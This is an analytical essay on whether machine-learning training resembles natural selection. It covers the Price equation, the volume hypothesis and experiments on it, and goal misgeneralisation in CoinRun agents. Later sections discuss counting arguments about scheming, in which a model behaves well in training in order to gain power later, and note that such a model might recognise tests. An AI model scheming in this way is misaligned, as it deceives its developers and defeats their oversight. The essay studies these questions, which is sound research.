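Karen Neander replied that Sober had considered only a single round of selection. When selection is cumulative, one round changes which variants can arise in the next. Suppose an organ requires two mutations, the second occurs once in a million births, and a million animals are born in each generation. If only 10 of them carry the first mutation, the two will occur together about once in 100,000 generations. If the first mutation is useful on its own and selection has spread it to every animal, they will occur together about once a generation. Selection has then made the complete organ 100,000 times more likely to appear, even though it did not produce the second mutation.

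According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Razeto-Barry and Frick hold a similar view. They grant that selection cannot explain the origin of a trait that arises by a single mutation, but they think it can explain a sequence of changes that would otherwise be very improbable.

Neander's reply shows that selection can help explain why a kind of organism exists. It is harder to say whether selection also explains why a particular organism has the organ. Denis Walsh and Joel Pust strengthened Sober's argument that it does not. They argue that without the selection, different parents would have bred and this organism would never have existed, so we cannot say that it would have existed without the organ. This assumes that an individual could not have had different parents, a view called origin essentialism. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, finds it surprising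 that the scope of a biological explanation should depend on such a doctrine, and says the argument uses a flawed test of what is relevant to an explanation.

*The Negative View of Natural Selection* rejects the argument that selection, by helping to explain why an organism exists, also helps explain why it has its traits. The same reasoning would imply that if a person's ancestors did well because they had an appendix, the appendix helps explain that person's opposable thumb.

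This problem mostly doesn't arise for trained models. A model usually keeps the same parameters throughout training while their values change, so we can say that the same model would have turned out differently with different training examples.

### Choosing among candidates and altering one

The simplest use of selection in machine learning leaves the model as it is. A program asks a language model for several answers to the same question, scores them and keeps the best. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being right, and the scorer can recognise a right answer, the chance of getting at least one right answer out of 16 is

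1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.81

The model's next single answer still has only a 10% chance of being right. As with the admission rule, the scoring explains why the user sees a right answer but not how the model can produce one. If the model never produced right answers, choosing among a thousand of its answers would not help.

Developers can make this selection cumulative by training the model on the answers that the scorer kept. If the training raises the chance of a right answer to 20%, the next 16 answers will include at least one right answer 97% of the time. Right answers to harder questions, once too rare for the scorer to find, may also become common enough to keep and train on. Neander's point applies here too, although the model acquires its new ability through the training, not the scoring.

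Evolutionary search selects among parameter settings. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes a popular version, CMA-ES. CMA-ES tries random settings around a current centre, ranks them by performance, and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best. Suppose the centre is at 0, the program tries −2, −1, 1 and 2, and 1 and 2 perform best. With equal weights, the new centre is 1.5, which the program has not tried. This is selection among candidates, but the result is more like a population average than a surviving organism.

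Reinforcement learning is a mixed case. A model tries out actions, each action earns a numerical reward, and the training program makes highly rewarded actions more likely. Suppose that a model chooses A or B with equal probability, and that A earns 3 and B earns 2. Let *p* be the probability of A, and let the model have one parameter, the logarithm of the ratio of *p* to 1 − *p*. A common method, called policy gradient, calculates how fast the average reward rises with this parameter:

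*p* × (1 − *p*) × (3 − 2) = 0.25

The gradient is the covariance between action and reward, and it equals the covariance between type and offspring number in the worked example. The program multiplies the gradient by the learning rate to get the size of its step. With a learning rate of 1, the parameter rises from 0 to 0.25 and the probability of A rises from 50% to 56%. In the population, A's share rose to 60%.

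The two processes differ more when A is rare. Reproduction multiplies the ratio of A's to B's by 1.5 in every generation, whatever their shares. If the probability of A is 1%, a policy-gradient step multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by only about 1.01. A variant called the natural gradient corrects for this by dividing the gradient by *p* × (1 − *p*). With a learning rate equal to the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405, it exactly reproduces the population's path of 50%, 60% and 69%.

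The model's actions compete for probability in this example, but they have no offspring. In a larger model, rewarding one action changes parameters that the model also uses in other situations, so it can alter behaviour that the model has never tried. In the worked example, by contrast, the A's spread without changing.

In ordinary gradient descent, the program alters a single set of parameters, so there are no candidates to select from. It therefore doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions, which require individuals that vary, or Millstein's definition, which requires that some organisms out of a larger number become parents. Gradient descent is much more like teaching Sam to read. The program does not take the other possible small steps, compare the results and discard the failures, so one could say that it selects the best step only in the sense that a ball rolling downhill selects its direction.

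Developers often train several models by gradient descent and release the one that performs best. Selection may then explain why that model was released, and training may explain how it acquired its abilities.

### Frank's common law

The case for treating all these methods as one kind of process rests on their mathematics. Frank proposes that they share a single equation:

change = metric × force + bias + noise

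The force is usually the slope of performance, meaning how fast performance improves as a parameter increases. The metric determines how far a given force moves the parameter. Bias is systematic change from other sources, such as mutation, and noise is random change that averages to zero.

For a population, the product of metric and force comes from the covariance term of the Price equation. A covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from the trait. In the worked example, the average number of offspring is 2.5, so the relative fitness of an A is 3 / 2.5 = 1.2 and that of a B is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. An A scores 1 and a B scores 0, which makes the slope 0.4. The variance of the scores is 0.25, and

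0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1

This is the rise from 50% to 60%. If one in six of the A's young mutates into a B, the bias is −0.1 and the share of A's stays at 50%. If nothing mutates but only 57 of the 100 surviving adults are A's, the noise is −0.03.

Gradient descent has no population and therefore no variance. Frank connects the two cases by letting the population shrink towards a single point. Suppose that an individual's performance is the cube of its parameter, and that individuals reproduce in proportion to their performance. The first two rows below are populations with an average parameter of 1, and the third is a single model whose parameter is 1:

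| | Variance or learning rate | Slope of relative performance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0, half at 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half at 0.9, half at 1.1 | 0.01 | 2.92 | 0.029 |
| One model at 1 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.03 |

As the population narrows, the slope of the best-fitting line approaches the slope of the curve at that point, which is the gradient. But the variance also approaches zero, so selection would eventually stop. In gradient descent, the programmer chooses a learning rate that takes the place of the variance. With a learning rate of 0.01, the single model moves almost exactly as far as the average of the narrow population.

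Other training methods use different metrics. Newton's method takes long steps where the slope changes slowly and short ones where it changes quickly. Adam, which is widely used to train neural networks, shortens the steps of parameters whose gradients have recently been large. It also adds momentum, which keeps a parameter moving in its recent direction. Momentum counts as bias in Frank's equation because it comes from past gradients, not the current one.

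Frank justifies extending the equation to a single model by pointing out that, once we know the metric, force, bias and noise, we don't need the frequencies of the types to calculate the change in the average. This is true of one step, but the frequencies affect the next. After A's share reaches 60%, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.24, and it keeps falling as the B's disappear, whereas a learning rate stays at 0.25 unless somebody changes it. If a program started at 0.5 and followed the same slope at that constant rate, it would reach 0.6 after one step, as selection does, but about 1.05 after six, which is impossible for a share of a population. Frank recognises that programmers choose their metric while the metric in evolution arises from the process itself, and that strong selection can exhaust the variation it needs.

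He also finds something like a population in a single noisy training run. When the noise is larger than the gradient, the parameters wander over a region, and their successive values sample it much as a population's members would. But these values do not compete with one another. A later value's better performance does not leave an earlier value with fewer descendants.

Frank presents the equation as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. Its categories are so broad that bias includes mutation, momentum and weight decay (a pull towards zero that programmers add to keep parameters small). The equation is useful for comparing algorithms, and it shows that variance and learning rate have the same role in the arithmetic. But an algorithm can fit such broad categories without having much in common with natural selection.

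### When selection follows the gradient

A stronger argument uses a model of selection in which the gradient appears as a result. A single parent produces an exact copy of itself and a mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent. The model requires several simplifying assumptions:

- each genome has a fixed performance, which does not depend on what other organisms are like;
- a genome is a fixed number of continuous quantities;
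- mutations are extremely small and equally likely in every direction;
- a larger advantage never reduces a mutant's chance of becoming the next parent;
- organisms do not mate or exchange genes.

Suppose that a genome consists of two numbers, and that performance rises by 2 for each unit of the first and by 1 for each unit of the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a mutation raise or lower one of the numbers by 0.1, with all four possibilities equally likely. Let the mutant's chance of becoming the parent be 50% plus its advantage in performance. A mutant with a higher first number then has a 70% chance, and one with a lower first number has a 30% chance. For the second number the chances are 60% and 40%. The average changes in the two numbers are

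first number: 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.3) / 4 = 0.01

second number: 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) / 4 = 0.005

They are in the ratio 2 to 1, like the slopes, so on average selection takes the same step as gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.005. The result also holds for larger populations if mutations are rare enough that each spreads to everyone or dies out before the next occurs.

One objection is that the model's "population" has only one descendant at a time. Selection in biology normally means that some individuals leave more offspring than others. In the model, a mutant either replaces its parent or vanishes, so two types never coexist in changing proportions. A defender can reply that the single genome stands for a whole population whose members are all alike between mutations. That is reasonable for some asexual organisms, but the equivalence then concerns the order in which types replace one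 another over a long period and leaves out how one type increases relative to another within a population, which is what causalists and statisticalists disagree about.

The two processes also agree only in their average direction. Most programs use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Suppose that some examples push two parameters up, that the rest push both down, and that the pushes cancel over the whole set. A batch will move the two parameters up or down together. In the mutation model they would vary independently, because mutations are equally likely in every direction and neither parameter affects performance overall. The processes differ in speed too. With a million parameters, a small random mutation typically changes performance by about a thousandth as much as an equally large step along the gradient.

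Even the agreement in direction is less informative than it seems. Over very small distances, performance differs between directions only in its slope. If mutations favour no direction and better mutants are more likely to win, the average step must follow the gradient, because nothing else in the model could set its direction. The equivalence shows that both processes are local searches, which improve a system by small changes using only nearby differences in performance. This similarity may be enough to support some arguments from evolution to the goals of trained systems, but it does not make gradient descent a kind of selection.

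Assuming fixed performance also excludes a good deal of biology. In Fisher's account of the sex ratio, a tendency to produce sons is an advantage only while males are scarce. The closest parallel in machine learning is a system that trains by playing against copies of itself, where a strategy's success depends on what its opponents have learned.

### Back-propagation and the assignment of credit

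Frank also sees a similarity in how selection and machine learning identify what contributed to success. Neural networks pass numbers through successive layers of simple operations, and back-propagation is the usual way of calculating their gradients. For example, a simple network with two parameters, *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.5, multiplies an input of 2 by *a* to get 6, then multiplies 6 by *b* to get 3. If the correct output is 5, the squared error is (5 − 3)² = 4.

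Back-propagation starts with the error and works backwards. A small increase in the output changes the error by −4 times as much. An increase in *b* raises the output by 6 times as much, so the derivative of the error with respect to *b* is

−4 × 6 = −24

An increase in *a* raises the middle number by twice as much, and the output then rises by half as much as the middle number did. The derivative with respect to *a* is therefore

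−4 × 0.5 × 2 = −4

Multiplying successive effects in this way is the chain rule of calculus. With a learning rate of 0.001, the program adds 0.024 to *b* and 0.004 to *a*, and the error falls from 4 to about 3.43. The fall of 0.571 is a little smaller than the 0.592 calculated from the derivatives, partly because each derivative is taken with the other parameter held fixed.

Frank (2026) claims that natural selection also works by a calculation like the chain rule, which traces reproductive success back to particular genes and changes their frequencies. He adds that interactions make it harder to assign credit correctly in both cases. However, he asserts the parallel with back-propagation without deriving it.

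Natural selection and gradient descent differ in how they treat features that have no effect of their own. If a harmless marking always accompanies keen eyesight, it spreads exactly as fast as the eyesight does, because births and deaths cannot separate two traits that always occur together. In a network, a parameter that has no effect on the output has a derivative of zero, however useful the parameters around it are, because back-propagation follows the network's actual connections.

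But something like hitchhiking can occur when the association is in the training data. Suppose a network learns to predict how many offspring an animal will leave from two inputs, one for eyesight and one for the marking. If every animal has both traits or neither, the two inputs are always equal. If the parameters that multiply these inputs also start at the same value, they will have the same derivative and grow equally. The derivatives are correct, since each parameter affects the prediction, but the network comes to rely on a marking that does not help animals reproduce.

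### Shared mathematics and shared causes

Frank also uses a simpler form of the chain rule, the product rule, which divides a change in a product into two parts. He shows that Fisher's theorem and the Price equation both have this form, and so does a method that Evelyn Kitagawa developed for comparing death rates. Suppose that 20% of the people in one town are old and 40% in another. In the first town 1% of the young and 5% of the old die each year, so the overall death rate is 1.8%. In the second, 1% of the young and 4% of the old die, and the overall rate is 2.2%. Kitagawa's method divides the difference between the towns as follows:

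0.4 points = 0.8 for the larger share of old people − 0.4 for their lower death rate

Fisher's theorem uses the same algebra, with genes in place of age groups and the genes' average effects in place of death rates. Yet neither town developed from the other, and nothing selected the old people. Economists use the same division to compare the wages of two groups. The equation fits both natural selection and a comparison of two towns, so two processes can fit it without having the same causes. Frank accepts part of this, since he calls the division purely descriptive until somebody specifies what would have happened otherwise.

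We can test whether the gradient is a cause by intervening on it. In the small network, the program stores the derivative of −24 in memory before using it to adjust *b*, so a programmer can overwrite it in between. If she replaces it with 0, *b* stays at 0.5. If she replaces it with 24, *b* falls to 0.476 and the error rises. Gradient clipping is a milder and routine intervention of this kind, in which the program shrinks any gradient above a chosen size so that a single batch cannot move the parameters too far. The stored derivative and the later value of *b* are distinct, and changing the first changes the second. On an interventionist account, the computed gradient is therefore a cause of what the model becomes.

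The covariance of 0.25 in the worked example has no such role. A biologist calculates it from the numbers of offspring after the births. If she writes down 0 by mistake, A's share is still 60%. To change the covariance itself, she would have to change the births that determine A's share.

Many causalists would object that this is the wrong comparison, because they identify selection with a difference in expected offspring, which experimenters can change before any births. Both processes then have causes that someone can manipulate. A statisticalist can still use the exclusion argument, that each organism's own capacities already cause everything attributed to selection. That argument is much less plausible for the program, where overwriting one stored number stops *b* from changing.

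Even for gradient descent, the equation alone does not determine which quantities are causes. Suppose that a batch contains four examples, which give derivatives of −4, −2, 1 and 1 for some parameter, with an average of −1. One program calculates this average, stores it and, with a learning rate of 0.01, adds 0.01 to the parameter. Another program never calculates the average. It applies the derivatives one at a time with a quarter of the learning rate, adding 0.01 and 0.005 and then subtracting 0.0025 twice. If the derivatives hardly change along the way, the parameter again rises by about 0.01. Someone could change the first program's result by overwriting the stored average, but in the second program the average only summarises four separate adjustments, as statisticalists believe selection summarises births and deaths.

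## Counting solutions or following the path of training

A program that follows a gradient causes its model to end up with certain parameters. But the gradient may do little to explain the model's behaviour if nearly any other way of fitting the same data would have produced a model that behaves similarly. This matters because a neural network can fit its training data in useless ways. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that a network for classifying photographs could learn randomly assigned labels as perfectly as the correct ones. Some settings of such a network's parameters merely memorise the training examples, while others generalise, giving right answers on new examples too. Both kinds fit the training data perfectly, yet training on correct labels usually finds one that generalises.

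The volume hypothesis explains this statistically. According to the hypothesis, most settings that fit the data generalise well, so almost any search would find one that does. (Parameters vary continuously, so one compares volumes of settings instead of counting them.) If this is right, the explanation is autonomous in Hacking's sense, because the result follows from the proportions whatever route the search took. The rival explanation is causal and holds that the optimiser's path leads to settings that generalise, even if they are rare.

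Suppose that 1,000 settings fit the training data, of which 900 compute a function F, which generalises, and 100 compute a function G, which does not. A program that tries settings at random until one fits will find F 90% of the time. Now suppose that the settings lie on a numbered line, with those that compute F at 1 to 900 and those that compute G at 901 to 1,000. No other settings on the line fit. A second program moves along the line in fixed steps until it reaches a setting that fits. If it starts at 1,200 and moves down in steps of 50, it stops at 1,000 and always finds G. If it starts at −200 and moves up in steps of 50, it always finds F. If it starts at 1,200 and moves down in steps of 350, it skips the settings that compute G and stops at 850, which computes F.

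We can therefore distinguish the two explanations by varying the starting point or the step size. A search that follows the proportions will keep finding F about 90% of the time. If the results change while the 1,000 settings stay the same, the path matters. A single result of 90% would prove little, because a search could find F that often for reasons unrelated to how many settings compute it.

### Random networks and trained networks

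One early argument for the volume hypothesis was that the choice of optimiser seemed unimportant. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports training one network with 11 gradient methods and 2 other methods. With every method, the network generalised far better than a simple linear model. But the 13 methods may share a bias, so comparing training with a search that follows no path is a better test.

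Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made this comparison for stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They trained a network a million times from random starts to tell odd from even numbers in the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits, and stopped each run once the network classified every training image correctly. They then recorded each trained network's answers on 100 new images. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of answers, a few tens made up 90% of the results. The researchers also estimated how likely each set of answers would be if the network's settings were chosen at random from those that fit the training images, and the same few tens made up 90% of the probability. The trained networks got 1.88% of the new images wrong on average, compared with an estimated 1.61% for the randomly chosen settings.

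Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise mainly because of a bias in their architecture that is present before any training. However, they could not feasibly guess settings at random until a network fit 10,000 images, so they calculated how such random networks would behave. They did this with a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

They also found that, with the optimiser Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 examples raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. The training path therefore affected the error, but the effect was small compared with the 50% error from guessing. Mingard and colleagues distinguish why networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better, and they think such adjustments bear on the second question.

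The two methods no longer agreed closely when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. The trained networks got 13.4% of new images wrong, compared with 5.8% for the randomly sampled ones. Sets of answers that both methods found made up 99.3% of the random sample but only 24.3% of the trained one. Mingard and colleagues suggest that how often training finds a set of answers tracks its volume only when some volumes are vastly larger than others, and that the volumes differed less with the corrupted labels.

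They compare their result to work on RNA evolution. Models predict that evolution will reach a folded shape with a probability roughly proportional to the share of genotypes that produce it, and naturally occurring RNA shows this pattern. Counting genotypes can therefore help explain which shapes arise, and selection can only favour a shape that has arisen. They regard the parallel with training as intriguing but unexplored.

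In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tried optimisers that do not use gradients. One, guess and check, draws settings at random until they classify every training example correctly. It is practical only with very few examples. Labelling images by coin toss would get all of 16 right once in 65,536 attempts, and all of 32 right once in about 4.3 billion. For such small training sets, Chiang and colleagues found that the methods without gradients did about as well as SGD on new examples.

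*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced this equality to the starting weights. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small networks on 16 images to tell 0 from 7. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD got 83.6% of new images right and guess and check got 82.8%. When they used standard starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3% and that of guess and check did not change.

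The large starting weights had stopped the training too soon. They produced large outputs, so once a network classified every training image correctly, its measured error was already tiny and the gradients were too small to change the network much more. Guess and check was unaffected because doubling all the weights in a layer of these networks doubles every output without changing which is largest.

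Peleg and Hein's experiment applies the test from the example with F and G. They changed where training started, and the results changed even though the proportions among fitting settings stayed the same. They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved almost all of them.

Peleg and Hein found that, after one pass through the data, the trained networks fitted it by margins similar to those of the random ones, and that among networks with similar margins the trained ones still did better on new images. These findings address an objection that a defender of the volume hypothesis could raise, that the comparison was unequal because the trained networks fitted the data by a wider margin.

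The experiment nevertheless supports part of the volume hypothesis. Guess and check got 82.8% right without using gradients, compared with 50% by chance. The architecture also explained the effect of adding layers, which made guess and check worse and made SGD worse or left it unchanged. But widening the layers improved SGD and made almost no difference to guess and check.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

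Theorists have since proved that the answer can depend on the network's width and depth. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network. The task is to recover a table of numbers from a few measurements, when the table has a simple pattern, such as every row being a multiple of the first. They proved that as the model gets wider, guess and check gets worse until it is no better than ignoring the data. For one version of the model, they also proved that as it gets deeper, guess and check improves until it is perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments. The result for depth is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found in real networks, so neither finding holds in general.

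In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that earlier tests had disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) had used far more, and estimated that in many cases typical weight settings that fit the training data generalise at least as well as trained networks.

To study the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights and so 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ settings. A program wanders among these by flipping a few weights at a time and estimates how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It avoids combinations that it has already met often, so it also reaches the rare ones. For handwritten digits, the accuracies of the smallest network on new images were:

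| Training images | Typical fitting setting | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Gradient descent's lead over random choice fell from 30 points to 13.5. With 600 examples, it was still 5 to 14 points ahead across three networks and two sets of images. Pakman and colleagues infer that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

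The trend depends partly on how one measures the lead. The typical fitting setting in the table makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio of its errors to SGD's falls from 1.6 to 1.4. The networks are also unusual, because their weights don't vary continuously as most networks' weights do.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved that random choice can work in networks with continuous weights. They consider choosing at random, with equal probability, among all the settings of a large network that fit the data, and assume that some much smaller network could explain the data. The large network can then reproduce the small one using some of its units, with the rest switched off. Weights leading out of the switched-off units can take any value. If there are 20 of these weights and each has 10 possible values, the small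 network corresponds to 10²⁰ settings of the large one. A function that needs most of the large network leaves few weights free, so it has far fewer settings. Their upper bound on the error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples, and a version of the result holds even when some training labels are wrong.

Madhow and Wang call their learning rule unrealistic, and use it to isolate what the architecture contributes. Their proof shows that a random choice would be good enough, but not that this is why gradient descent succeeds. In a town where nearly every restaurant is good, a visitor who follows a guidebook will eat well. The proportion of good restaurants may be enough to explain why the meal was good, but we need the guidebook to explain why the visitor ate at that particular restaurant.

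A similar doubt applies to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), which measured the volumes around settings that fit the training data but generalise badly. These were much smaller than the volumes around the settings that training normally finds, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But the volumes could differ in this way even if the optimiser avoided the bad settings for another reason, and the paper acknowledges that gradient descent has further biases towards generalisation.

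The evidence so far suggests that architecture explains much of why networks generalise at all, and that the optimiser's path adds something in most of the small networks where researchers have compared the two directly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the simplest form of the volume hypothesis unrealistically strong and sets out more moderate forms. None of the experiments described here compared training with random choice in a large language model.

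### Counting goals

Some writers on AI safety have used a similar count to predict what goals a trained system will have. A 2023 report by Joe Carlsmith examines scheming, where a model behaves well in training so that it can later gain power and pursue its own goals. A model with almost any long-term goal, from making paperclips to proving theorems, might behave well to stop its developers from changing that goal. All such goals would then fit the training equally well. A model that is not scheming must have one of a narrower set of goals. On this argument, most goals that fit the training belong to schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer.

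According to *Counting arguments in AI safety*, the general form of a counting argument is that if a space contains many more X's than Y's, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith's report distinguishes two versions. In the strict version, all the goals that fit are equally likely, so if 990 out of 1,000 lead to scheming, the chance of a schemer is 99%. In the "hazy" version, the premise is only that many different goals would lead to scheming, and the conclusion is that training would need some particular feature to avoid them all.

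In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, for example, there are 10³⁰ possible sets of answers to the 100 new images. More than half of these sets contain between 47 and 53 errors, and fewer than one in 10²⁴ contain 3 or fewer. Anyone who treated the sets as equally likely would have predicted an error of about 50%, but the trained networks averaged 1.88%.

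The prediction fails because it counts each function once, even though many more settings compute some functions than others. Suppose the 900 good settings in the earlier example all compute F, while the 100 bad ones each compute a different function. The chance of generalising is then 90% if we count settings and less than 1% if we count functions.

More broadly, Belrose and Pope object to the principle of indifference, which says to treat alternatives as equally probable when we have no reason to prefer any of them. The result depends on how we list the alternatives. If a list has one honest goal and nine scheming ones, the principle makes honesty 10% likely. If we divide the honest goal into nine (to help people briefly, to help them politely and so on), honesty becomes 50% likely, although nothing about the model has changed. They also doubt that a model has an inner goal distinct from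 its behaviour. If it doesn't, a list of goals may not correspond to anything in the model.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares these arguments to a creationist one. Creationists conclude that useful proteins must have had a designer because only a tiny fraction of possible proteins do anything useful. This ignores cumulative selection, which does not search at random. The comparison is unfair to Carlsmith in one respect, because useful proteins spread by helping organisms reproduce, whereas a schemer and an honest model would, by assumption, do equally well in training. The comparison with generalisation is closer, since settings that memorise and settings that generalise also do equally well in training.

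One reply to Belrose and Pope is that overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely to do well on new ones, was a serious problem until people invented techniques to overcome it, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. Peleg and Hein's experiment is partial evidence against this reply. They deliberately left out several of the usual techniques, and their networks still got 96.3% of new images right after training on 16 images. But they used standard starting weights, which are themselves a result of engineering, and the wrong starting weights lowered accuracy by about 13 points.

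A stronger reply is that failure would look different in the two cases. In the generalisation experiments, a network that has only memorised its training images fails on new images from the same source. A schemer would pass this kind of test, because it would behave well until it could gain by behaving badly. The success of neural networks on new images therefore shows that this form of counting argument is unreliable, but it is weak evidence that trained models do not scheme.

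The hazy version survives the objection about equal probabilities, but it is much less informative. Many functions would also have made a network generalise badly, and training avoided them without anyone excluding them one by one. We can conclude little from the number of bad goals unless we have some idea of how probable training makes each one.

### What a count has to measure

Walsh made a similar complaint about fitness, that it changes with how we describe a population. In the pond case, a biologist could find out which description was right by watching where the young went. The equivalent here is to look at how training works.

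In the example with F and G, suppose that the walking program always uses steps of 50 and starts equally often at −200 and at 1,200. It finds F half the time, although 90% of the fitting settings compute F. We can predict its results by counting starting points, weighted by how often the program uses them. A programmer can confirm this by starting at −200 three times out of four, which raises F's share of the results to 75%. A count explains what training finds when the results depend on the shares that the count measures, and one can show this dependence by changing those shares and seeing the results change with them.

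Mingard and colleagues came close to meeting this standard for the answers networks give to images. They chose a measure based on how weights are randomly distributed before training, and checked its predictions against a million training runs. That measure fails for the starting weights in Peleg and Hein's experiment.

The counting argument about goals has no such measure, and it is not obvious whether one would favour schemers. By Madhow and Wang's reasoning, functions that need less of the network have more volume. A goal such as making paperclips may be simple to represent, which would favour schemers. But a schemer also needs part of the network to work out that it is in training and what its developers want to see, which leaves fewer weights free.

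To test such a measure, researchers would have to train many models from different starting points and compare how often each goal appeared with how often the measure predicted it would. Mingard and colleagues could make this kind of comparison for images because a network's answers are easy to record. But a schemer and an honest model would give the same answers in training, so researchers would first need some other way to tell which goal a model had.

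## How to establish what a system was trained for

Goals that produce the same behaviour in training can produce different behaviour elsewhere, so researchers can sometimes tell them apart by changing a model's surroundings. They can also change the training itself and see whether a different model results. Both kinds of experiment test the common explanation that a trained system does something because it was rewarded for it. This explanation may mean only that the behaviour and the reward went together in training, or it may be a causal claim that a different reward would have produced different behaviour.

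### Agents that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent (a program that chooses actions) starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play the game from the pixels on the screen (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and in every level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

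Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent that had only memorised a sequence of moves would have got stuck or died. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its abilities in new surroundings but appears to pursue something other than what earned it reward.

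An agent that always runs right will touch some coins by accident. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it, so it may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who knew only the 59% figure might have concluded that the agent had partly learned to look for coins.

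These results also fitted the hypothesis that the agent might have been heading for the wall, rather than just running right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent carried on through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. The critic and the part that chose the agent's actions therefore relied on different proxies for the coin, although both were trained on the same rewards.

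Sober's distinction between selection of and selection for does not resolve this case. A harmless marking spreads without helping its bearers, but running right helped the agent because it led to the coin, so "the agent runs right because running right earned reward" is a true causal explanation. The mistake is to infer from the reward for touching coins that the agent will go wherever the coin is.

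Moving the coin shows what a trained agent's behaviour depends on, but finding out which feature of the training caused this requires changing the training. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Randomising only 2% of the levels made the agents much less likely to run past the coin, and randomising more reduced this further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent found coins anywhere in a level. The coin earned the reward in all of these runs, so its fixed position was one cause of the agents' running past it, and the reward rule alone did not determine what they learned.

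These experiments do not fully explain why the agents learned about direction rather than coins. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn stand-ins that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. They rewarded another agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The rewards had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learned.

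A stand-in need not match the reward perfectly either. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game that rewarded opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training, chests were twice as common as keys. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

Tests like these can distinguish only between goals that the testers thought to compare. They also assume that the system does not change its behaviour because it recognises a test. That assumption is safe for CoinRun agents, but for a model suspected of scheming it would assume what the test is meant to establish.

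### From evolution to trained goals

Langosco and colleagues compare their agents with humans, who evolved under selection for genetic fitness but care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. They trace public discussion of this analogy to at least 2016. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned that training could produce a model that itself optimises for an objective different from its designers', which they called mesa-optimisation. Langosco and colleagues point out that the CoinRun agents do not demonstrate this, because a system can pursue the wrong goal without running an internal optimisation process. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the comparison with evolution to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

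One can set out the argument in five steps:

1. Among our ancestors, certain appetites, such as a taste for rich food, went with leaving more descendants.
2. Those appetites became common.
3. Surroundings changed, and people kept the appetites even where they no longer led to more descendants.
4. So a process that favours one thing can produce creatures that pursue another.
5. Training favours reward, so it may produce systems that pursue something else.

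The first three steps require only that appetites correlated with number of descendants in the past and that this correlation later weakened. Someone who regards selection as a summary of births and deaths can accept these steps, and can add that the appetites helped individual ancestors to survive. The fourth step needs only one example, whatever "favours" means. One example is also enough for the fifth step if it means only that a high reward does not guarantee a matching goal, and CoinRun supports that claim more directly than evolution does.

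People often draw a stronger conclusion, that training will probably produce goals as remote from the reward as human aims are from fitness. The argument for this assumes that whatever separated human aims from fitness also operates in training. That is a claim about causes, but the causes could lie in the lives of individual organisms, so the argument does not require selection to be a population-level cause. It does require more than a record of which types increased, because we cannot infer from that record alone what a different process would do.

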